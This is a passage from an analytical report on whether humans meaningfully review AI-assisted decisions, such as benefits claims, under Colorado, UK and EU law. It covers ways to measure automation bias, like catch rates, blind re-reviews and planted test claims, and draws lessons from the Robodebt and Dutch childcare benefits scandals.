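The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Staney, the rules were still not final on 3 December 2026, although the attorney general had adopted them two weeks earlier. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. The law gives rejected candidates no new right to sue.

Enforcement is also on hold. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law in federal court, and the US government has joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April, a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause the case (US District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). The order bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order was issued before SB 26-189 replaced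 the earlier AI act, but it applies to SB 26-189 too because it covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session.

xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file that request. If 19 November counts as final adoption, the deadline is 17 December 2026. The court will need time to rule after that, so organisations will probably have legal duties from 1 January without any immediate risk of a penalty. The order goes further than a delay, because it protects violations during this period even after enforcement begins.

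### Objections to the presumption

Business groups objected to the low threshold before the department had drafted any rules. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, contrasted Colorado's "non-de minimis factor" with California's requirement that technology replace or substantially replace human decision-making. It warned that Colorado's broad wording could disrupt routine business and leave companies with different obligations in different states.

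The October draft presumed that an AI output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued that this confused correlation with causation, because the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool. By this reasoning, the draft penalised accuracy and weakened the incentive to have people review decisions. It also fit poorly with the statute, which requires that the output actually affect the outcome.

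Crenshaw is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence. In the benefits office, a caseworker who decided every claim correctly without seeing the tool's recommendation would still agree with it 94% of the time. Staney's account of the adopted rules no longer lists agreement among the conditions for the presumption. If that condition has been dropped, the presumption now covers any relevant output the organisation reviewed, even one its staff rejected, which is not what the Chamber wanted. Disagreement would then only be a way to rebut the presumption.

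The objection about incentives is weaker. An organisation can rebut the presumption by showing that its staff reviewed the evidence properly, so it has more reason to provide real review than if a signature were enough. It also holds the records of what its staff opened and for how long, whereas a rejected applicant usually has only a letter. If the applicant had to prove that the recommendation influenced the decision, even a process like Cigna's bulk denials would be hard to challenge without leaked documents.

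However, careful reviewers would have extra work, because they have to document the checks they already do. If caseworkers at the benefits office needed an extra minute per check to note what they had examined, they could complete only 180 full checks on a 900-claim day, instead of 194. The software could record some of this automatically.

Other groups thought the draft was too weak, and in October the privacy organisation EPIC joined two consumer and children's groups in urging Colorado to strengthen its rules.

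### When the safeguards fall away

Under all these laws except SB 947, real human involvement can exempt a decision from the special protections. That is reasonable if the person would have caught a mistake, but someone can meet a legal test of involvement and still follow wrong advice. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, who were free to choose any rating, corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. A court would have good reason to call their involvement meaningful, and a patient they misjudged would then have no claim to the safeguards for automated decisions.

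The patient would still have other protections, such as negligence law. Similarly, a benefits claimant can usually appeal, and anyone can rely on discrimination law. But the patient may have no way to learn that a computer's advice caused the error. Someone who doesn't know this is likely to challenge the wrong thing. For example, a benefits claimant might send the same payslips again when the tool had misread them.

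Huq argues that British public law can fill part of this gap through the duty to inquire, which comes from the 1976 *Tameside* case. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. The secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but had not found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock concluded that the secretary had not taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the legal question.

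Huq proposes that an authority relying on AI must inquire into the tool as well as the facts of the case. The authority should have enough information about whether the tool is suitable and reliable for the decisions in question, and should find out more the more heavily it relies on the tool. This duty would apply even if an official was meaningfully involved, so it would cover decisions that Article 22C leaves out.

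The duty is not very demanding, though. What inquiries to make is mainly up to the authority, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with them. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether that standard is strict enough for decisions to which AI contributes significantly. Huq replies that the standard can adapt, because when an authority depends on a tool, information about the tool's reliability may become central to a rational decision. Huq proposes how courts should apply an existing duty, but has not identified a ruling that already applies it this way to AI. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it would not help someone turned down by a private employer or insurer.

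Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article explicitly names as automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override that output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

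These duties still apply when a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, even if the system only advises. Some systems that do not materially influence decisions are exempt, such as those that only perform a preparatory task, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed this to 2 December 2027. The article's main weakness for a busy office is that it covers what the overseer is able to do but sets no minimum time for a review. A caseworker with training on automation bias and a prominent override button may still have only two minutes for each claim. Training also did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from following errors planted in ChatGPT's advice.

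### The benefits office at 900 claims a day

At 900 claims a day, caseworkers fully check 194 claims and glance at the other 706. Suppose the office were subject to each of these laws in turn. (California's privacy regulations do not extend to public benefits.)

| Law | 194 claims with a full check | 706 claims with a glance |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, after SCHUFA | Uncertain, because staff see the recommendation but also examine the evidence | Probably automated decisions, if the ruling extends to an organisation's own tool |
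| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably meaningful involvement, so no Article 22C safeguards | Probably solely automated, so the safeguards apply |
| Colorado's adopted rules | Presumption applies, but the office can probably rebut it | Presumption applies, and the office has little evidence to rebut it |

A caseworker who only glances at a claim has the authority to disagree and may have years of experience, but has not examined substantial information or had time to do so. In Colorado, that makes the presumption very hard to rebut. In the UK, the office might argue that an experienced official saw every claim, and without final guidance or much case law, it is hard to be sure a court would reject that argument. If a court did reject it, the office would also have to satisfy the restrictions in Article 22B for any claims involving medical evidence.

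The 194 full checks cover about 12 of the tool's errors, of which caseworkers find about nine and miss two or three. A claimant harmed by a missed error probably has no Article 22C rights, because a caseworker spent 15 minutes on the file. A claimant with the same misread redundancy payment probably does have those rights if the caseworker only glanced at the file. Both receive the same kind of letter, which doesn't show how long the caseworker took. If the office describes its process as "a caseworker reviews every recommendation", it may treat all 900 decisions as human ones.

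Huq's duty to inquire would apply to the whole process rather than to each file. The office depends on the tool for more than three-quarters of its claims, so it should at least know how often the tool is wrong and whether it tends to misread particular documents. But an authority that measured the 6% error rate and considered it acceptable might well satisfy the duty, even though about 45 claimants a day would still have uncorrected errors.

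Rights to human review can also take staff time away from the original checks. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 200 of the 900 claims. If caseworkers choose claims to check at random, about 157 of those refusals get only a glance. If a quarter of those claimants asked for a review, and each review took 15 minutes, the office would need about 590 minutes a day, enough to turn 45 glances into full checks. Unless the office hired more reviewers, some of that time would come from checking new claims, and new claimants would be less likely to get a full check.

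## How can an organisation tell whether its staff still decide?

The benefits office cannot tell from signatures which claims its caseworkers checked rather than glanced at. The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that staff follow, is the easiest figure to count because the software already stores both the recommendation and the decision, but it barely changes when staff stop checking.

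### Acceptance rate and catch rate

If caseworkers override only wrong recommendations, the acceptance rate is 1 − e × c, where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and c is the catch rate, the share of those wrong recommendations that caseworkers override.

| | 360 claims a day | 900 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (6%) | 21.6 | 54 |
| Share of claims fully checked | 77% | 22% |
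| Errors caught (80% of those checked) | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| Catch rate | 62% | 17% |
| Acceptance rate | 96.3% | 99.0% |

The catch rate falls by almost three-quarters, but the acceptance rate rises by less than three percentage points. Since the tool is right on 94% of claims, the acceptance rate can only range from 94%, when staff catch every error, to 100%, when they catch none. A manager who saw it rise to 99% might conclude that the tool had improved.

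The figures are harder to interpret if staff also override correct advice. If caseworkers on the 900-claim day wrongly rejected 3% of the correct recommendations, the acceptance rate would be 96%, the same as on the quiet day, although the office would be making more mistakes than before. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends also examining individual cases. Setting staff a target for overrides would therefore be a mistake.

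The ICO proposed that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they assessed the case, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Routine agreement alone is not enough to flag a reviewer, because even a perfect caseworker would agree with this tool 94% of the time.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate. At the benefits office, an override rate of 1% against an error rate of 6% would be a clear warning. But somebody has to measure the error rate on current claims, because a figure from the supplier's tests may not apply to them.

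An average for the whole office can also hide a difference in how carefully staff review recommended approvals and refusals. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who carefully considers the successful candidate's score and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. An organisation should therefore calculate its catch rate separately for recommended approvals and recommended refusals.

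### Comparing first and final judgements

When a caseworker accepts a recommendation, they may have reached the same view independently or given up a different one. The office can tell which happened if caseworkers record their own judgement before they see the advice. If the office also knows the right answer, it can count negative consultations, which are cases where a caseworker abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice.

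Negative consultations are best measured as a share of the cases in which the person was right at first and the tool was wrong, because only those cases could become negative consultations. Such cases are rare in a real office. Among 200 claims, the tool would be wrong on about 12, and caseworkers might have decided ten of those correctly on their own. One or two changes of mind would then alter the share by 10 or 20 percentage points.

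Counting negative consultations also misses partial shifts. If advice had led a pathologist to change an accurate estimate of 60% tumour cells to 30%, the change would not have counted as a negative consultation, because both figures are above the experiment's 25% threshold.

Weight of advice captures such shifts, by measuring how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

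Suppose a caseworker estimates a claimant's monthly income at £1,200, the tool gives £1,600, and the caseworker settles on £1,500. The weight of advice is the £300 revision divided by the £400 gap between the first estimate and the advice, or 0.75. It would be 0 if the caseworker ignored the tool and 1 if they adopted its figure. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero.

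Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment in which general practitioners moved about 54%. Neither figure is a target, because the same weight of 0.75 improves the estimate if the claimant earns £1,600 and worsens it if the claimant earns £1,200.

Some versions of the measure also lose information. The original formula gives a negative value when someone moves away from the advice and a value above 1 when someone overshoots it. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues divided the size of the shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. A caseworker who lowered their figure from £1,200 to £1,000 after the tool suggested £1,600 would score −0.5 on the original formula but 0.25 on the revised one, as if they had partly followed the tool.

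Even so, this version showed that the pathologists relied more on the AI under the countdown, an increase that the count of negative consultations did not show.

Weight of advice adds little when a caseworker can only approve or refuse. When their first judgement differs from the recommendation, the weight is 1 if they switch and 0 if they do not. The average weight across these cases is therefore the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. The switch fraction does not show whether the changes were improvements either.

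*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found no consensus on a standard measure. Twenty of the studies tested novices, and 20 had more than one step, with people typically deciding before they saw the advice. Many offices show staff the advice immediately, so they have no first judgement to compare with the final decision.

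Recording one takes time. If the caseworker has to form a proper view of the claim, each first judgement takes as long as a full check. It also changes the work that the office wants to measure. On a 900-claim day, caseworkers give most claims only a glance, so a sample in which they examine every file before seeing the recommendation would say little about those claims. (Some researchers recommend first judgements as a remedy for automation bias for the same reason.)

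### What influence measures found in four medical studies

The difference between agreeing with advice and being influenced by it can be large. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied a set of measures to four earlier studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's advice and then made a final diagnosis. The paper reports 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions in total, although its descriptions of the four studies add up to 314 clinicians.

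One of the measures, the influence index, compares how closely the clinicians agreed with the AI before and after they saw its advice. It adjusts both figures for the agreement expected by chance, then subtracts the "before" figure from the "after" figure. A value of zero means that the advice did not increase the clinicians' agreement with the AI.

| Study | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Decisions changed after the advice | Influence index |
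|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 6% | 0.00 |

Clinicians agreed with the AI at nearly the same rate in the X-ray and MRI studies, but those reading X-rays changed their minds four times as often. In most cases where the radiologists in the MRI study agreed with the AI, they had reached the same conclusion before seeing its advice. A hospital that tracked only agreement would have thought the two groups used AI in much the same way.

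The measures also revealed the opposite of automation bias, which is rejecting correct advice. When clinicians' first answer was wrong and they then saw correct advice, they kept their own answer nearly twice as often as they accepted the advice in the endoscopy study, and about seven times as often in the MRI study. An organisation that looked only for staff who follow wrong advice would miss this.

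The individual figures are less reliable than the general point. The X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists, each reading 12 images, which gives 84 pairs of decisions. The MRI index of zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which every subgroup of radiologists has an index between 0.03 and 0.18. It is safer to conclude that the advice had little influence than that it had none. Campagner and colleagues did not correct for their many comparisons, and most of the AI advice was simulated. Committing to a first answer may also have made the clinicians more reluctant to change it, in which case the advice would have had more influence on people who saw it immediately.

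### Deciding a sample of cases again

In a blind re-review, a second person decides a sampled case without seeing the advice or the first decision. This happens after the original caseworker has finished, so unlike recording a first judgement, it does not alter the work being measured.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, uses a similar procedure for firearms. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that a second examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions, but in a blind verification the laboratory hides them. A manager records both results before the two examiners discuss any difference.

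The benefits office could do this in four steps:

1. Select claims at random from all signed decisions, including those in which the caseworker accepted the recommendation.
2. Remove the recommendation, the tool's summary, the first decision and the caseworker's notes from the copy of the file.
3. Give the reviewer enough protected time for a full check.
4. If the two decisions differ, ask a third person to settle the case without knowing which decision came first.

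A random sample of decisions can reveal errors that appeals and complaints miss, because those come only from people who suspect a mistake and can challenge it. The sample should include cases where staff accepted the AI's recommendation, since most uncorrected errors are among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing a sample of these cases for rubber-stamping.

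Suppose the office re-reviews 20 claims a day for 20 working days. The tool would have been wrong on about 24 of these 400 claims. Caseworkers would have caught about 15 of those errors at the quiet-day rate, but only four at the busy-day rate. Four out of 24 is consistent with a true catch rate between about 7% and 36%. A month of re-reviews could therefore show that the catch rate had fallen far below 62%, but not measure it precisely.

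The re-reviewer will miss some errors too. If the re-reviewer missed a fifth of the 20 errors that caseworkers had left uncorrected, the office would find 16 and estimate its catch rate at 20% instead of 17%. The problem is more serious if the tool's reading of a document has become part of the case record. A re-reviewer who sees "monthly wage: £1,600" in the file, without the original letter about the redundancy payment, is not really working blind.

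Two people may also disagree on a claim that has no single right answer. To measure how often this happens, the office could have two people independently re-review some of the claims. If they disagree on 4% of them, a similar rate of disagreement with the original decisions would not be evidence of a problem.

### Test cases with known wrong advice

A random sample of claims contains few wrong recommendations because the tool is usually right. To find 50 of them, the office would need to re-review about 830 claims, which would take about 210 hours. Alternatively, it could put 50 test claims with known wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the caseworkers correct. Even if they fully checked every one, this would take only 12.5 hours of their time, plus the time to prepare the claims.

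Staff should not know which claims are tests. *Blind testing in firearms*, an account of a blind testing programme, warns that announced tests may overstate accuracy, partly because analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues report that Houston's laboratory submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. To disguise the samples, a separate quality division studied ordinary submissions, invented names and addresses, and sent the samples in through the police property room.

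Airport security has had more difficulty making tests realistic. Many airports insert images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags to test whether security staff notice them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners at one European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags.

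If staff can recognise a test, they may learn to look for signs of tests instead of signs of errors. Suppose caseworkers recognised one in five test claims and always decided those correctly. A true catch rate of 17% would then appear to be 34%. The office can reduce this risk by basing its test claims on real errors that blind re-reviews have found, with the personal details changed. It should also vary the errors, because staff who catch most misread redundancy payments may still miss forged tenancy agreements.

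Frequent tests may also make staff more alert, because people are worse at detecting rare events. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments on whether planted targets improve the detection of rare real ones. If they do, frequent testing would be useful in itself, but the catch rate measured during it might not hold after the tests stopped.

Planting errors in live work also raises ethical problems. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. The safest way is to invent a claimant, because changing the recommendation on a real person's claim could lead to a wrongful refusal, which staff might forget to correct. Real claimants would still wait slightly longer while staff deal with the test.

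The organisation must also keep invented cases out of other systems. Houston's laboratory limits its fingerprint tests to property and non-violent crimes because its examiners search prints from those cases only in a local database, which keeps the test prints out of the state and federal databases. A benefits office would need to block payments to invented claimants and keep their records out of fraud checks and any data used to train the tool. It should tell staff in advance that some claims are tests, but not which ones.

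### Logs of time and opened files

Case-management software can record how long a claim was on the screen and which documents the caseworker opened. These logs are cheap, cover every claim, and are good evidence that a full check did not happen. A caseworker who never opened the bank statements did not check the income against them, and one who signed a decision within seconds cannot have done a full check.

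Logs are much weaker evidence that somebody did check. A document may be open while the caseworker is on the phone, and a person can read the right page without questioning the tool's interpretation of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They were confident in their checks, which could have looked diligent in an activity log, but they missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

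Average review times can also hide cursory reviews. Builder, Defender, Breaker recommends comparing the median review time with the time available. At 360 claims a day, the benefits office's median is 15 minutes, but 83 claims got only a glance. It is more informative to measure the share of claims reviewed in less than a minimum time, and better still to measure the share in which the caseworker opened the document that mattered, such as the employer's letter for a claim involving redundancy pay.

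The logs may contain too few wrong recommendations for managers to rank individual staff. In the benefits office's monthly sample of 400 claims, each of the 12 caseworkers would have handled only about two, so a personal catch rate of 0% or 100% could easily be luck. Airport screeners see the inserted images frequently, so their scores can rest on many observations. EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate on these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

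Ranking staff by their logs would also encourage them to make the logs look better without reviewing claims more carefully. They could leave a file open to increase their recorded review time, or click through every document without reading them. The office can reduce this incentive by reporting results for teams, restricting access to individual records and deleting those records after a fixed period. It may still need individual records to investigate a serious error or to find out who has too many claims.

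### A minimum set of records

The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log each override with the reasons for it and to document the method and size of any sample used for testing. An override log alone would cover about nine of the benefits office's 900 claims on a busy day. To find out what happened to the others, the office needs at least the following records:

| Record | Claims covered |
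|---|---|
| The recommendation as staff saw it, the tool's version and the final decision | All |
| The number of claims received and caseworkers on duty that day | All |
| Time spent before the decision and source documents opened | All, reported by team |
| A short reason for the decision | All overrides and a random sample of acceptances |
| The blind reviewer's decision and the final ruling on any disagreement | 20 random claims a day |
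| The planted error, whether staff corrected it and whether they recognised the test | 50 test claims every six months |

The office needs to save each recommendation when the tool makes it, because a later version may produce a different one. It should also record the daily workload, to compare catch rates on quiet and busy days, and enough about claimants' circumstances to compare error rates between groups over time. Collecting first judgements takes too long to do routinely, but the office could do it for a short study.

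The blind re-reviews are the main continuing burden. Doing twenty a day takes 300 minutes, or 7% of the office's working time. If the same 12 caseworkers do them on a 900-claim day, they have time for 23 fewer full checks and catch about 1.1 fewer errors. But the re-reviews find about 0.8 wrong decisions a day. If the office corrects those, the net effect is about one extra uncorrected error every three days.

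## Why are early harms dismissed as edge cases?

An office that does not run blind re-reviews or test claims learns about its mistakes mainly from complaints. Because early complaints are few and staff can usually fix each one, they are easy to treat as edge cases, meaning rare exceptions that reveal nothing about the system as a whole. Some are, but in two national benefits scandals, Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials had warnings for five years or more before their governments stopped the harm.

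### How 1,100 wrong refusals a year can look like exceptions

The benefits office decides 900 claims a day and gets about 45 wrong. Suppose an average of 4.5 of those errors are refusals, all caused by the tool misreading redundancy payments as wages. A manager could reasonably call one claim in 200 a very low rate, but over 250 working days it adds up to 1,125 people wrongly refused.

High average accuracy can hide who is harmed by a fault. Suppose the people harmed all belong to a group that makes 8% of claims, such as former agency workers whose payslips have an unusual layout, and the fault leads to a wrong refusal in about one in 16 of the group's claims. If the office's other mistakes fall evenly on everyone, its overall accuracy can still be 95%, even though it decides only 89% of this group's claims correctly, compared with 95.5% of other people's.

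Staff tend to handle complaints one at a time. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal against its bulk denials. If the same share of the 1,125 complain, the office receives about 56 complaints a year, or about one a week, and each of its 12 caseworkers sees about five. A caseworker reads the employer's letter, approves the claim, apologises and closes the complaint. The claimant gets the right result, but nobody asks whether the tool misreads other letters like that one.

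The other 1,069 people do not complain. Some may not know that the decision was wrong, because the letter says only that their income is too high. In *Australian Social Services Scandals*, Carney (2026) describes how Australia's benefits agency misallocated earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit periods. The mistake went undetected from 2004 to 2020. The errors were small, and a claimant would have had to redo the agency's arithmetic to find one.

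When a complaint does lead to questions, they are likely to be about the caseworker who signed the refusal. The log shows that the caseworker spent two minutes on the claim and never opened the employer's letter. A manager may conclude that the caseworker was careless and arrange training. The criticism may be fair, but any colleague with the same queue would probably have made the same mistake, and the tool keeps misreading the letters.

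Even honest managers also have reasons to put off looking further. Reopening 1,125 refusals for a full check would take about 281 hours, almost four days' work for the whole office. The backlog would grow immediately, and the office might owe money to hundreds of people.

### How warning signs become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can get used to danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the damage, concluded that the remaining safety margin was large enough, and approved further flights. They then judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted.

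Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The warning signs look obvious in hindsight, but at the time they were weak or mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without any. Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the organisation's rules instead of knowingly breaking them.

Something similar could happen at the benefits office. After the first complaint about redundancy pay, a manager notes that the tool sometimes misreads one-off payments and that staff can correct this on request. By the tenth complaint, staff see the error as a familiar problem with a standard fix, though ten such complaints on the first day would have caused alarm.

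### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. It applied a fixed formula automatically, and its designers wanted as little staff involvement as possible. It is therefore evidence about ignored warnings, not automation bias.

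The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, explains that the formula took a person's annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The formula averaged the A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so this person seemed to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who could not show otherwise received a demand for repayment.

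Carney reports that fewer than one in ten clients had stable fortnightly incomes, according to the department's own data. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

There were warnings about the robodebt scheme before it began. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes the reservations that an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, which designed and ran the scheme, had that year about the lack of testing.

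A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later established what happened to these warnings. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compiled by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, reproduces parts of its report. The proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The department went ahead even after a later pilot suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

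The errors were common from the start, but formal challenges were rare. The Canberra Times reported that in 431 cases dating back to 2016, a tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, while in another 114 it accepted averaging as appropriate. The 431 cases amount to about 0.05% of the false debts. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2023) accuses the government of "gaming" the tribunal by not appealing any of 220 rulings that the scheme was invalid. The first level of the tribunal sat in private and an appeal would have made the rulings public, so without one, other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing about them.

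Staff who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended, according to Bannister in *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. In January 2017, a journalist passed to the minister warnings about incorrect debts from a worker at Centrelink, the agency's benefits service. The commission found that the minister dictated a response in less than 15 minutes without addressing those debts. A month later, The Northern Daily Leader reported, compliance officer Colleen Taylor emailed the department's most senior official, alleging that Centrelink was effectively "stealing" from its customers. Taylor retired in mid-2017 after her warnings went unheeded, according to The Canberra Times.

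The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for ministers. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman questioned averaging again in 2018, and officials replied that it used the best available evidence. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019, almost five years after the first legal warning, that aspects of it were unlawful.

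Vaughan describes people who accept a growing risk in good faith, so deliberate deception does not fit her account. Other parts of Robodebt fit it better. Officials judged success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so wrong debts counted towards the target. The royal commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. Officials may have reviewed those cases individually, but neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole in response to the deaths.

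The minister's office also gave the public a one-sided sample of debts. The commission's report, as quoted by the blog northcoastvoices, describes a strategy of publicising "legitimate debts", preferably large ones. When a debt turned out to be wrong, the department contacted the recipient privately.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance under a policy set by the Ministry of Social Affairs. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the House of Representatives, describes an "all or nothing" approach to mistakes. A parent who had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution could have to repay the whole year's allowance.

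The administration also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected their childcare provider of fraud. In a case known as CAF 11, it cut off 232 families in 2014 and made almost all of them repay what they had received since 2012. Investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the families' childminder centre.

| When | Who warned | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Social Affairs officials told their minister that full repayment was very severe for parents who did not know the rules | The rules stayed the same |
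| Late 2014 | Tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution | Social Affairs officials rejected the idea without putting the proposal to their minister |
| March 2016 | The CAF 11 parents' lawyer asked the National Ombudsman for a second time to investigate | He sent her back to the tax administration's complaints department, and began an investigation in November |
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, an official asked to examine CAF 11, wrote that the administration had acted reprehensibly and should offer compensation | Managers kept assessing parents one by one and did not tell the minister about the memo |
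| August 2017 | The Ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation | The minister told parliament there was no evidence of unnecessary serious harm |

The government ended the all-or-nothing approach in December 2019, more than six years after the first of these warnings. By then it had compensated 280 of the 287 parents it counted in CAF 11. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that Palmen later became junior finance minister, responsible for redress.

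The head of the tax administration and two successive junior finance ministers told the inquiry that they had at first seen CAF 11 as an isolated case. They had some grounds for this, since the administration had stopped cutting off whole groups in 2016 and they believed this had fixed the fault. But the new procedure did nothing for parents who were already in debt. Much as Vaughan described, they had examined a warning sign, found an explanation and treated the matter as settled. The head of the administration told the inquiry, "I could of course have asked if there were many more."

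There were. Between 2012 and 2019, the administration judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, which prevented them from getting a repayment plan they could afford. A later random check found 94% of these judgements unjustified by the standards of 2020. (That does not mean 94% of the people were innocent, since some judgements failed the check because nobody had properly recorded the reason.)

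The administration also had a financial reason not to look for harm. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that money every year by reducing incorrectly awarded benefits. Information did not reliably reach ministers either. Two former ministers described a "layer of loam" between themselves and their officials, and warnings got lost when one minister handed over to the next. Vaughan found that NASA's structure also kept information from people who needed it, and called this structural secrecy.

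The authorities also used a model that learned from past applications to select risky ones for manual checks. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found the model discriminatory because it used Dutch citizenship as an indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that a second parliamentary inquiry also criticised the use of dual nationality as a risk factor. These findings concern how the authorities chose people for checks and do not establish whether staff deferred to the model, so the Dutch affair is also weak evidence about automation bias.

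Officials in both countries blamed the recipients, treating them as if they had hidden income or committed fraud. Neither affair shows an organisation blaming the member of staff who signed, but blaming either individual leaves the process unexamined.

### Some edge cases are real

Both governments held inquiries because the harm was serious and widespread. Complaints that turn out to be typing errors don't lead to inquiries, so these two cases cannot show how often officials are right to treat a complaint as isolated. Even in the benefits office with the redundancy fault, about 40 of the 45 wrong decisions a day have other causes, and many of those may have nothing in common.

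Overreacting is expensive too. The Dutch government expected several thousand victims but compensated 44,000 people. NL Times (2026) reported a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that at least 20,000 of them were not victims and had received €30,000 or more each, which would total at least €600 million. The same sources said senior officials and politicians had repeatedly ignored internal warnings about this too.

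A single complaint can be enough to reveal a wider problem if its cause would obviously affect other people. In Robodebt, the case of one person who had worked for half the year was enough to show that an average cannot establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The benefits office could take the employer's letter from its first complaint, find a few similar letters and run them through the tool. If the tool misreads those too, the office should investigate immediately. Counting complaints is more useful when the cause is unclear and the only clue is who has been complaining.

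### When a cluster should trigger an investigation

Suppose the office upholds five complaints in a quarter, and four come from a group that makes 8% of claims. If every claim were equally likely to lead to an upheld complaint, the probability of at least four from this group would be:

5 × 0.08⁴ × 0.92 + 0.08⁵ ≈ 0.00019

Chance alone would therefore produce such a cluster in about one in every 5,200 quarters that have five upheld complaints. The probability that the cluster is a coincidence also depends on how common real faults are.

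The group may complain more readily, perhaps because a local charity helps its members. If they complain twice as readily as other people, their expected share of complaints is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.92), or 14.8%. Chance would then produce the cluster about once in 470 times.

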